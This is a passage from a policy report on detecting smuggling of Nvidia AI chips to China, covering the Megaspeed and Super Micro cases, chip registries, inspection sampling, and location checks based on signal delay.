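The customer may have been Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, but this is unconfirmed. Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, has links to the Shanghai data centre, and the company has Malaysian subsidiaries. Shipping records also show that its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Gigabyte has declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

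The Shanghai evidence is also weaker because it is a borrower's description of its collateral, and borrowers sometimes pledge equipment they do not have. The lender had good reason to check, since it would want to seize the rack if the borrower defaulted, but the reports do not mention an inspection. The serial number also identifies only the rack, so it cannot show whether the 72 chips inside are the ones Gigabyte installed.

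Most of the other hardware in Chinese loan records is harder to trace. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes filings in a central-bank registry of pledged and leased equipment. The filings cover up to 764 servers and modules but do not show whether the chips were banned or when they entered China. One entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a total speed of "989 PFLOPs", or about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is very close to the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. The H800, which Nvidia sold legally in China until late 2023, has the same 16-bit speed, so the entry narrows down the kind of chip but does not show whether anyone broke the law. A serial number and a date of first sale would probably settle that question.

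### The China Telecom chips and the Malaysian seizure

The security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips inside China Telecom's network, but this appears to be a separate case from the Shanghai rack. Lava's finding became public in October, a month before Bloomberg's. The 32 chips are enough for four ordinary eight-GPU servers, whereas the Shanghai rack holds 72 chips. The published accounts do not connect the two cases.

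Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava also found the chips through monitoring systems linked to the network. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026) identifies the monitoring software as Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which publishes readings such as GPU temperature and load, and says it was accessible without a password.

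This is good evidence that someone was running B300s but weak evidence of where they were, because a telecoms carrier's network can include customers' machines and China Telecom also operates outside mainland China. It also doesn't show who sold them. DCGM Exporter normally labels its readings with each GPU's UUID, so Nvidia might be able to match the UUIDs to serial numbers and then to a server builder. After that, an investigator would face the same gap as in the Gigabyte case.

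On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips by looking in the free trade warehouse zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The shipment was worth $12 million, or about $400,000 a server. That price is plausible for servers with eight GPUs each, which would mean about 240 chips in total.

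Customs said the servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, but named neither. Goods passing through a free trade zone may never enter the country for customs purposes, so a search of ordinary import records could miss them. But the officers had the hardware in front of them, so before the servers reached their destination, they could read every serial number and ask the builders who the first buyers were.

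### What a chip registry would add

In each of these cases, an investigator needs to know who held a chip between its first sale and its discovery. A chip registry would record that information as each transfer happened. Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips this way in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying limits on AI training. In Shavit's scheme, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would use the snapshots to check what a developer had done. A developer could avoid these checks by using chips the inspectors did not know about, so Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply chain and track who owned each chip.

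In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald adapted the idea to export controls, suggesting that BIS run a registry of chip sales and inspect a random sample of the registered chips. The inspections are essential because a registry contains only what people report, and a smuggler can falsely report that a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur.

A workable registry might record these events:

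| Event | Who reports | What they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Serial number, UUID, public half of the device key, model, TPP |
| Assembly | Server builder | Which GPUs are in which chassis |
| Sale or lease | Seller and buyer, separately | New holder, date, address, licence or exception |
| Move | Holder | Old and new addresses |
| Repair | Repairer | Old and new serial numbers, and where the old part went |
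| Use as collateral | Lender | Borrower, serial number, address |
| Scrapping or theft | Holder, and the recycler or police | Date and proof |

Separate reports from buyer and seller would catch some simple frauds. If a distributor reports selling 200 GPUs to a reseller who reports receiving 150, the mismatch shows that 50 are unaccounted for. Colluding buyers and sellers could avoid this check by filing matching reports. Scrapping needs particular care, because a holder who wants to sell a chip secretly could report it destroyed. An approved recycler could confirm the serial number before shredding the chip.

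The Gigabyte case suggests that the record should also include when a machine is pledged as collateral. Lenders want to know exactly which machine they can seize and whether someone else has a claim on it, so they would record serial numbers for their own benefit. That is probably more reliable than expecting resellers to do so out of duty.

Storing the data would be cheap. If each of Nvidia's 7 million or so recent GPUs changed hands four times on its way to a data centre, the registry would hold 28 million transfers, which is a small database by commercial standards. Correcting errors would cost more. If 0.5% of the entries were wrong, the registry's staff would have 140,000 discrepancies to resolve, most of them accidental. Scanning bar codes and reporting whole shipments at once would cut that number considerably.

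The designer of a registry also has to decide who can search it. BIS or another authority would need to see full histories, while an auditor might need only the records for chips at one site. A prospective buyer mostly needs to know whether a chip is registered to the person selling it, so the registry could return just a yes or no. The warranty database that Bloomberg used is a useful model because the public could use it to identify the builder but not the customer.

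### Enrolling chips already sold, and the example of phones

A registry that covered only new chips would take years to become useful. To include older ones, Nvidia and the server builders could enter their past sales, and each recorded buyer could then confirm that it still had the chips or name the company it sold them to. The authority could treat chips still unregistered after a deadline as suspect, and Nvidia could refuse warranty repairs for them. Holders of smuggled chips would not come forward, so the hundreds of thousands already in China would stay outside the registry. But lawful buyers would avoid unregistered chips, and resellers would find it harder to present diverted chips as ordinary second-hand equipment.

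Mobile phones have had something similar for decades. Networks check a phone's 15-digit number, called an IMEI, against lists of stolen phones. Eight digits identify the model, six identify the individual phone, and the last catches typing errors. The phone industry's association, the GSMA, allocates the model codes and runs a shared list of lost and stolen phones. Some countries also require registration. When Pakistan began blocking unregistered phones in 2019, it let phones already active on its networks stay connected, so millions of owners did not have to register.

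Phone registries work because a phone is of little use without a network, and networks can block a stolen phone even if nobody reports its sale. An AI chip needs no such connection, so a chip registry would depend on reports and inspections unless chips also had to make regular remote attestations. Thieves can evade a phone registry by reprogramming some phones with another phone's IMEI. A chip registry would be harder to fool this way if it stored the public half of each chip's device key.

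### Registries under an international agreement

Under export controls, a registry only has to show whether chips have left the places where they are allowed to be. An international limit on AI training would require a registry that covers chips everywhere, because a chip in Texas or Beijing would count towards the limit as much as one in Malaysia.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide registry as part of a plan for pausing the largest training runs. Together with chain-of-custody records and customer checks, the registry would track chips and specialised components from production to the organisations using them. They compare the system to income tax. Customer checks and licences would prevent violations, much as withholding tax from wages prevents evasion, and audits would catch some of the rest. They acknowledge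 that the political will for this may not exist, and that some of the plan's other mechanisms, particularly changes to the chips themselves, are not ready.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty along similar lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would bring clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, about two servers' worth, into monitored facilities. Such a threshold spares small owners from registration, but inspectors would have to watch for people assembling a large cluster from many small lots.

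A treaty registry would have some advantages over the American one that Fist and Grunewald proposed. Member governments could open the books of their own resellers, which would remove the main obstacle in the Gigabyte case. But a government might itself hide chips. It could leave existing stock off its declaration or understate a domestic factory's output, and there would be no foreign seller's ledger to check the factory's figures against. The registry would be more reliable for chips whose makers and buyers were in different countries than for those a country made and used itself.

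### Inventory duties for approved data centres

The United States has already tried a small version of a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets data-centre operators vetted by BIS receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

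These duties address a gap that Avellar and Grunewald note in the ordinary record-keeping rules, which do not require inventory logs. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many it still has. If the Malaysian buyer of the Gigabyte rack had been under the same duty, its first report would have been due by about the middle of 2026, several months before the rack appeared in the loan filing. The buyer would have had to declare the rack missing or lie to BIS about it. But six months is still a long time when a smuggler can fly a rack to another country in a day.

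It is unclear whether the programme survived the November 2026 rule. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the requirements as they stood in August, which included security standards and a record of export compliance, or a credible plan for both. They referred to "National" and "Universal" validated end users, categories from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally rescinds that rule and amends the parts of the EAR that contain the programme and the record-keeping rules, but its official summary does not mention validated end users.

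The two newer categories therefore probably no longer exist. The original 2024 programme may well be back in force, but this is an inference from Morrison Foerster's description of the rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. An operator would need to check the amended Part 748 of the EAR before accepting a shipment under an existing authorisation.

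## Check the hardware in person or by video

Sales records, registries and inventory reports are only as accurate as the information the chip's holder provides, so someone eventually has to look at the hardware. An inspector can visit the data centre, watch it by video, or ask the owner to send in particular chips.

### An on-site inspection

Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure that either BIS or an accredited private auditor could follow:

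1. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, an inventory with serial numbers, and a map of the racks.
2. The company names the staff who will guide the inspectors and sends their credentials. The inspectors check these on arrival.
3. The inspectors count the chips and compare the total with the inventory and with the figures BIS holds.
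4. They read the serial numbers of a random sample and look for labels that someone has moved or replaced.
5. They check that the sampled machines work.
6. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report listing the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

The count can be useful even without a reliable list, because some buildings are obviously too small for the chips they are supposed to hold. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s need more than 12 megawatts, and a building with a 2-megawatt supply cannot be running all of them.

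Asking for documents first warns the company that a visit is coming. BIS could avoid this by requiring companies to keep the documents up to date and then sending inspectors unannounced. The inspectors should also choose their sample after they arrive, from the seller's list of what it shipped.

### How many chips to check

If a fraction *f* of the chips on the list is missing, and an inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

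1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, each pick has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a chip that is present, and the inspector finds nothing wrong only if every pick does so. For a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, the inspector needs to check about *n* = 3/*f* chips. The last column assumes five minutes to find each chip and read its label.

| Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance | Inspector's time |
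|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

The size of the site makes little difference to the number of checks needed. If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks are enough whether the site should have 5,000 chips or 100,000. A very small site needs slightly fewer. For example, 51 checks are enough if 10 chips out of 200 are missing.

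Inspectors can easily miss smuggled chips if they check chips that sit together. Smugglers tend to move whole servers, so the eight GPUs in a server are usually all present or all missing. An inspector who picks eight servers and reads every GPU in them collects up to 64 serial numbers but has only eight independent chances of finding a gap. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance of finding one is 34%, rather than the 96% that 64 independent checks would give. Reading one GPU in each of 59 servers takes more walking but raises the chance to 95%.

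### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with diverting its servers to China. They accused the men of showing inspectors replicas in place of the missing machines.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, worked with Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, and false documents named that company as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked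 them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a value. At $400,000 for an eight-GPU server, about the price implied by the Malaysian customs seizure, that would be nearly 1,300 servers with about 10,000 GPUs.

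The buyer still had to show auditors the servers it was supposed to have. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store its servers, and that Super Micro's auditors saw some of them at a warehouse in August 2025. The Commerce Department later planned an inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Prosecutors described this as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say in their announcement whether it worked.

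Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. This appears to be the only conviction in the case so far, and it does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang.

Press reports of the plea can overstate how much of the case has been proven. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), for example, puts the value of the technology the men conspired to divert at $2.5 billion. In the Justice Department's announcement, $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought.

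On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies as a front for orders that were really for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

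| Person | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who arranged the orders | Has pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Manager in Taiwan who arranged the orders | Fugitive |
| Sun | Broker who prepared the replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts |
| Shao | Financier who coordinated shipments to China | Newly charged; fugitive |

Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but the only source for the new date is *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

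### Why reading more labels does not catch replicas

The sampling formula assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will find a gap. If a convincing replica fills the gap, a larger sample may not help. Suppose the inspector has a chance *q* of recognising a replica. The chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − fq)^n

If replicas stand in for 5% of the chips and the inspector recognises one in ten, checking 59 chips uncovers the fraud only 26% of the time. Getting back to 95% takes 598 checks. If the inspector cannot recognise the replicas at all, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough. These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume the inspector has an independent chance of recognising each replica. Replicas from the same workshop look alike, so an inspector fooled by the first will probably accept the rest.

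Attestation solves this problem because a replica has no device key. The inspector turns on a sampled machine, challenges each GPU and checks the response against Nvidia's record for the serial number on the label. The inspector should connect to the machine directly and keep it off other networks so that a genuine chip elsewhere cannot respond in its place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first and then confirming with attestation, since attestation takes more time and equipment.

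A few such tests would be enough to detect fraud on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case. If 90% of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing two at random would expose at least one replica 99% of the time. Testing them in the warehouse would be difficult, because the servers are in boxes and an eight-GPU server needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket supplies. The inspector would have to take the chosen servers to a data centre, or move their GPUs into a machine that already works.

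The older A100 has no suitable device key. An inspector could time it on a heavy calculation, which would expose an empty case or a much weaker chip but would not show whether this was the specific A100 listed on the export licence.

### What inspectors found at Megaspeed

Accounts differ on how many of Megaspeed's chips Nvidia's inspectors were able to see. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), the inspectors counted about 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 or more GPUs that the company reportedly acquired as part of hardware purchases worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

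In late October 2026 Jensen Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs "and counted every one", as *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reports. Five weeks later he told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look in some of the boxes. Both statements could be true, because Nvidia could have counted every GPU installed in a rack without knowing what was in the boxes or how many GPUs had never reached the site.

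A check that started from sales records would probably have found a gap of this size quickly. If 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs were absent, looking for ten serial numbers chosen at random from those records would have revealed at least one missing GPU 99% of the time. But Nvidia would have needed a list of every GPU that Megaspeed had bought, including those inside servers from other companies. It would also have needed to treat any box it could not open as a failed check, because otherwise an operator could pass any inspection by choosing which boxes to keep closed.

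The US government's inquiry began before the cut-off. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department started examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring raised concerns. US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

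In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List over suspected diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on that list. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US interests, so it is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

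The indictment of 8 December went further, alleging that the three defendants, Liaw, Chang and Shao, diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of them with ties to the Chinese military. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

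Sources disagree even on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said it was June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), citing CNBC, dates the block to October 2025. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. Some of these chips may have been in servers that other companies had already bought, in which case a block on Nvidia's own sales would be slow to take effect.

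It is also unclear what Nvidia knew. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. None of these inquiries has produced a public account of where the missing GPUs are.

### Fixed cameras and guided video tours

Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald consider three alternatives. They rate each for how hard it is to evade and how much access it requires:

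| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Short-notice return of named chips | High | Relatively invasive |

A method rated "high" is hard for brokers, shell companies and well-resourced state-linked groups to evade. A sophisticated evader can get around a method rated "medium". The ratings reflect the researchers' judgement and aren't based on tests. The high rating for on-site inspections seems right only if inspectors turn machines on. Inspections that only check labels would deserve a lower rating, given what prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants prepared.

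Fixed cameras have a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would carry a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so an auditor could confirm which camera had sent the footage. A second camera would record anyone who interfered with the first. Laser scanners could separately check for movement around the racks. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial model they found stamps its footage with the time and place.

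A camera cannot show which GPUs are inside a closed server, so it is most useful after inspectors have visited and confirmed what is in the racks. Footage showing that nobody has since removed a server lets them rely on that result for longer.

In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. These unexpected requests make it harder to pass off an old recording or an AI-generated scene as live video. They do not reveal whether a server is a physical replica, so the auditor should also ask for an attestation from the server on the screen. Even that leaves some doubt, because the auditor cannot see where the server's cables lead.

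All of these checks could also miss an unlisted warehouse if the auditor sees only the data centres on a company's list. The IAEA discovered this weakness in Iraq, where its inspectors relied heavily on visits to individual facilities in the late 1980s and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

### Asking for named chips back

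BIS could have owners ship some chips in for inspection instead of visiting them on site. It would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit. Owners would have to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send chips from an unauthorised place.

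The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It can't prove this, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours. But a smuggler would have to remove the right chip from a customer's server and get it out of China in time, and do this again for every request. Embassy staff would also need to guard against replicas and swapped labels, which they could do by installing the chip in a test server and requesting an attestation.

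Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centres replace failed GPUs anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. That is fewer than five GPUs a year, so the rate is only a rough guide.

Return requests would add proportionally more replacement work for owners with smaller fleets. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, an owner with 100,000 GPUs already replaces 450 annually, so 59 requests would add 13%. An owner with 10,000 GPUs replaces 45, so 59 requests would more than double the work. BIS could reduce the load on each small owner by spreading its requests across many of them, but it would then learn less about each one.

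Downtime could cost more than the courier. Technicians normally have to shut down a whole server to remove one GPU. If an eight-GPU server is out of use for three days and each GPU would rent for $3 an hour, the owner loses about $1,700 per request, or $100,000 for 59 requests. If a spare is on hand and the swap takes two hours, the loss falls to about $50 per request. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS keep a stock of chips to lend. Lending spares would be harder for rack-scale machines like the GB300 NVL72, where the GPUs share circuit boards with other processors and an owner might have to send several chips at once.

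The government would also have costs, because each embassy or office would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

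## Measure a chip's location from signal delay

Inspections and return requests reach only a few chips at a time, and each one requires someone to travel. If a chip is running, a computer at a known location can instead send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This check costs very little, and an authority could repeat it daily for every chip in a fleet. But it is imprecise, since a good result places the chip within about 100 km and a bad one can't rule out most of the world.

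### Why satellite positioning and internet addresses are weak evidence

A phone finds its position from GPS satellite signals. These signals often cannot get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and AI chips have no antenna to receive them. An owner could connect a receiver to the server, but would then control the receiver. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, so a cheap transmitter can imitate it. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS cites one team that did this for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

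Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate, and a later IAPS design note suggests using them as an extra check for data centres near a restricted border. But a genuine signal shows only where the antenna is, so someone would still have to establish that the chips were in the same building.

Internet addresses are easier to collect because every message carries one, and commercial databases list each address's probable location, but these databases contain many errors. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015), an early paper on checking locations by delay, also points out that users can hide behind a proxy, a relay whose address appears in place of their own. Even a correct address may identify only a network, which is why Lava could not say where the B300s on China Telecom's network physically were.

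| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | Easy to imitate; poor reception indoors |
| Wi-Fi networks or phone masts | 50–500 m in cities | Needs an antenna; relies on insecure protocols |
| Internet address | City or country, if the database is right | A proxy hides the real address |
| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | Coarse; needs a network of trusted servers |

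Brass and Aarne recommend signal delay despite its poor precision because it is the hardest of these location methods to fake. Export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so an error of 100 km is often acceptable.

### How a time becomes a distance

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with a device key. The chip's owner first has to let the landmark's messages through the data centre's firewall. A check then goes like this:

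1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
5. The verifier converts that time into a maximum distance.

The landmark keeps the shortest time because congestion can only slow a message. Even if only one exchange in five avoids the queues, 20 exchanges have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The landmark times each exchange using only its own clock, so the measurement does not depend on the chip's clock.

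The landmark measures the round-trip time, *T*. This includes the message's journey to the chip, the chip's processing time *P*, and the journey back. If the chip is a distance *d* away and the signal's top speed is *v*, the two journeys together take at least 2*d*/*v*. So:

T − P ≥ 2d / v, and therefore d ≤ v × (T − P) / 2

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. With times in milliseconds, the limit becomes:

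d ≤ 100 km × (T − P)

If 5 ms remain after subtracting the processing time, the chip is within 500 km. The trips to and from the chip can take different amounts of time, because the formula uses only their sum.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne followed a message from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km.

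If the owner delays the chip's answer, *T* increases, which raises the limit. Delay can therefore make the chip seem farther from the landmark than it is, but not closer, so a smuggler cannot use it to pass a check that the chip would otherwise fail.

### Ruling out China from Singapore

Suppose a GPU is recorded as being in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the verifier has a landmark in Singapore. The nearest part of China, excluding disputed islets in the South China Sea, is the southern tip of Hainan island, about 1,960 km away. A signal in glass fibre takes at least 19.6 ms to travel there and back, so a faster reply shows that the GPU is not in China.

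Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than glass fiber. They carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A verifier who wants to allow for any possible link must receive a reply in under 13.1 ms.

| Round-trip time, less processing | Limit in glass fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Could the chip be in China? |
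|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only with a link faster than glass fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

A chip in Johor should pass either test easily, since it is only a few tens of kilometres from the landmark. The stricter test becomes a problem when the nearest landmark is several hundred kilometres away.

ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a policy paper from an advocacy group and a company that sells location checks, uses much the same example. The paper calls faking a shorter distance to the server "physically impossible". This is true only if the verifier calculates distance using a signal speed that no link can exceed.

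Brass and Aarne are more cautious and warn about dark fibre, which is spare cable capacity that a company can lease for its own traffic. Messages on dark fibre avoid the queues and detours of the public internet, but they still travel through glass, so they cannot exceed 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Dark fibre is therefore a problem only for a verifier who assumes a slower, typical speed. Abdou and colleagues cite an estimate that internet traffic covers distance at about four-ninths of the speed of light, or 67 km per millisecond of round-trip time. On that assumption, an answer after 15 ms would put the chip 1,000 km away, but with a straight private fibre it could be 1,500 km away. A verifier can use typical speeds to guess where an honest owner's chip is, but cannot safely use them to rule out a country.

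### Why finding a position is harder

One fast answer is enough to show that a chip is not in China. Slow answers to other landmarks do not weaken that conclusion, whatever caused them. To find the chip's position, the verifier needs several landmarks in different directions. Each gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so it is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

That area can be very large if the verifier uses hard limits. Replacing the limits with estimates from past measurements shrinks it, but the result then depends on how well the estimates fit local networks. The IAPS design note recommends a curve that about 95% of past measurements between landmarks satisfied. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls combining the distances a separate technical challenge. One alternative it gives is to use each landmark's past data to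 estimate how likely the chip is to be in each area, then choose the area that best fits all the landmarks. It suggests this could be especially useful for sites near a restricted country.

An owner can also distort an estimated position by delaying the answers to only some landmarks. One experiment cited by Brass and Aarne moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

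Abdou and colleagues designed their method to resist this by testing a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. They choose three servers that form a triangle around the claimed location, measure the delays between the servers and from each server to the device, and treat the delays as distances. Lines from the device to the three corners make three smaller triangles. The areas of these triangles add up to the area of the large one if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. Extra delay normally makes the small triangles bigger, so a device that adds delay is more likely to fail the test.

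In tests on machines in the United States and Canada, this method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false location claims (97%) that were more than 200 km from the truth. Abdou and colleagues had in mind an adversary with a laptop trying to watch another country's television or log in to someone else's account. They did not test the method against anyone with the resources of a state.

A verifier would also have difficulty proving that a chip *is* in China. A slow answer could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor on a congested network. Only a fast answer to a landmark in or near China would prove it, and a smuggler would have no reason to let the chip give one. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a violation.

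### When signing takes longer than the journey

A signal takes only 3 ms to travel 300 km and back through fibre, and a chip may take longer than that to sign its answer. Suppose a chip takes between 30 and 32 ms to sign, and the landmark receives the answer after 40 ms. Without correcting for signing time, the verifier could place the chip only within 4,000 km of the landmark. Subtracting the minimum signing time of 30 ms reduces that limit to 1,000 km.

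The verifier has to subtract the shortest possible signing time, because subtracting the average would make the limit too small whenever the chip signed faster than average. In this example, the 2 ms of variation can add as much as 200 km to the limit. As with Tee and Happel's fingerprints, a larger danger is that an owner might speed up the computation, for example by raising the chip's clock speed. If the owner cut the signing time from 30 ms to 20 ms, the chip could be 1,000 km farther away and still answer on time.

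Subtracting the time for an ordinary ping, an unsigned test message to the same server, from the time for a signed answer can cancel out part of the network delay. The difference should be close to the chip's signing time. A much larger difference would suggest that the server had forwarded the challenge to a chip elsewhere. But the owner controls the server and could slow down its answers to pings, so the comparison is mainly useful for diagnosing faults at honest sites.

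The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a better solution in 1993. The device first commits to a string of secret random bits without revealing them. The verifier then sends bits one at a time, and the device immediately returns each one combined with one of its secret bits. The verifier times only these fast replies. Afterwards, the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange, and the signing can take any amount of time. On an AI chip, the fast replies would have to come from circuitry that the owner could not separate from the chip, because otherwise a helper near the landmark could send them. Nvidia's documented attestation procedure has no such fast step.

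Most AI chips cannot run the network side of the exchange, so the server's ordinary processor must handle it. The IAPS design note says this processor should only pass on the chip's signed messages and must never have access to the key. Newer products that put the processor and the GPU in one package make the two harder to separate.

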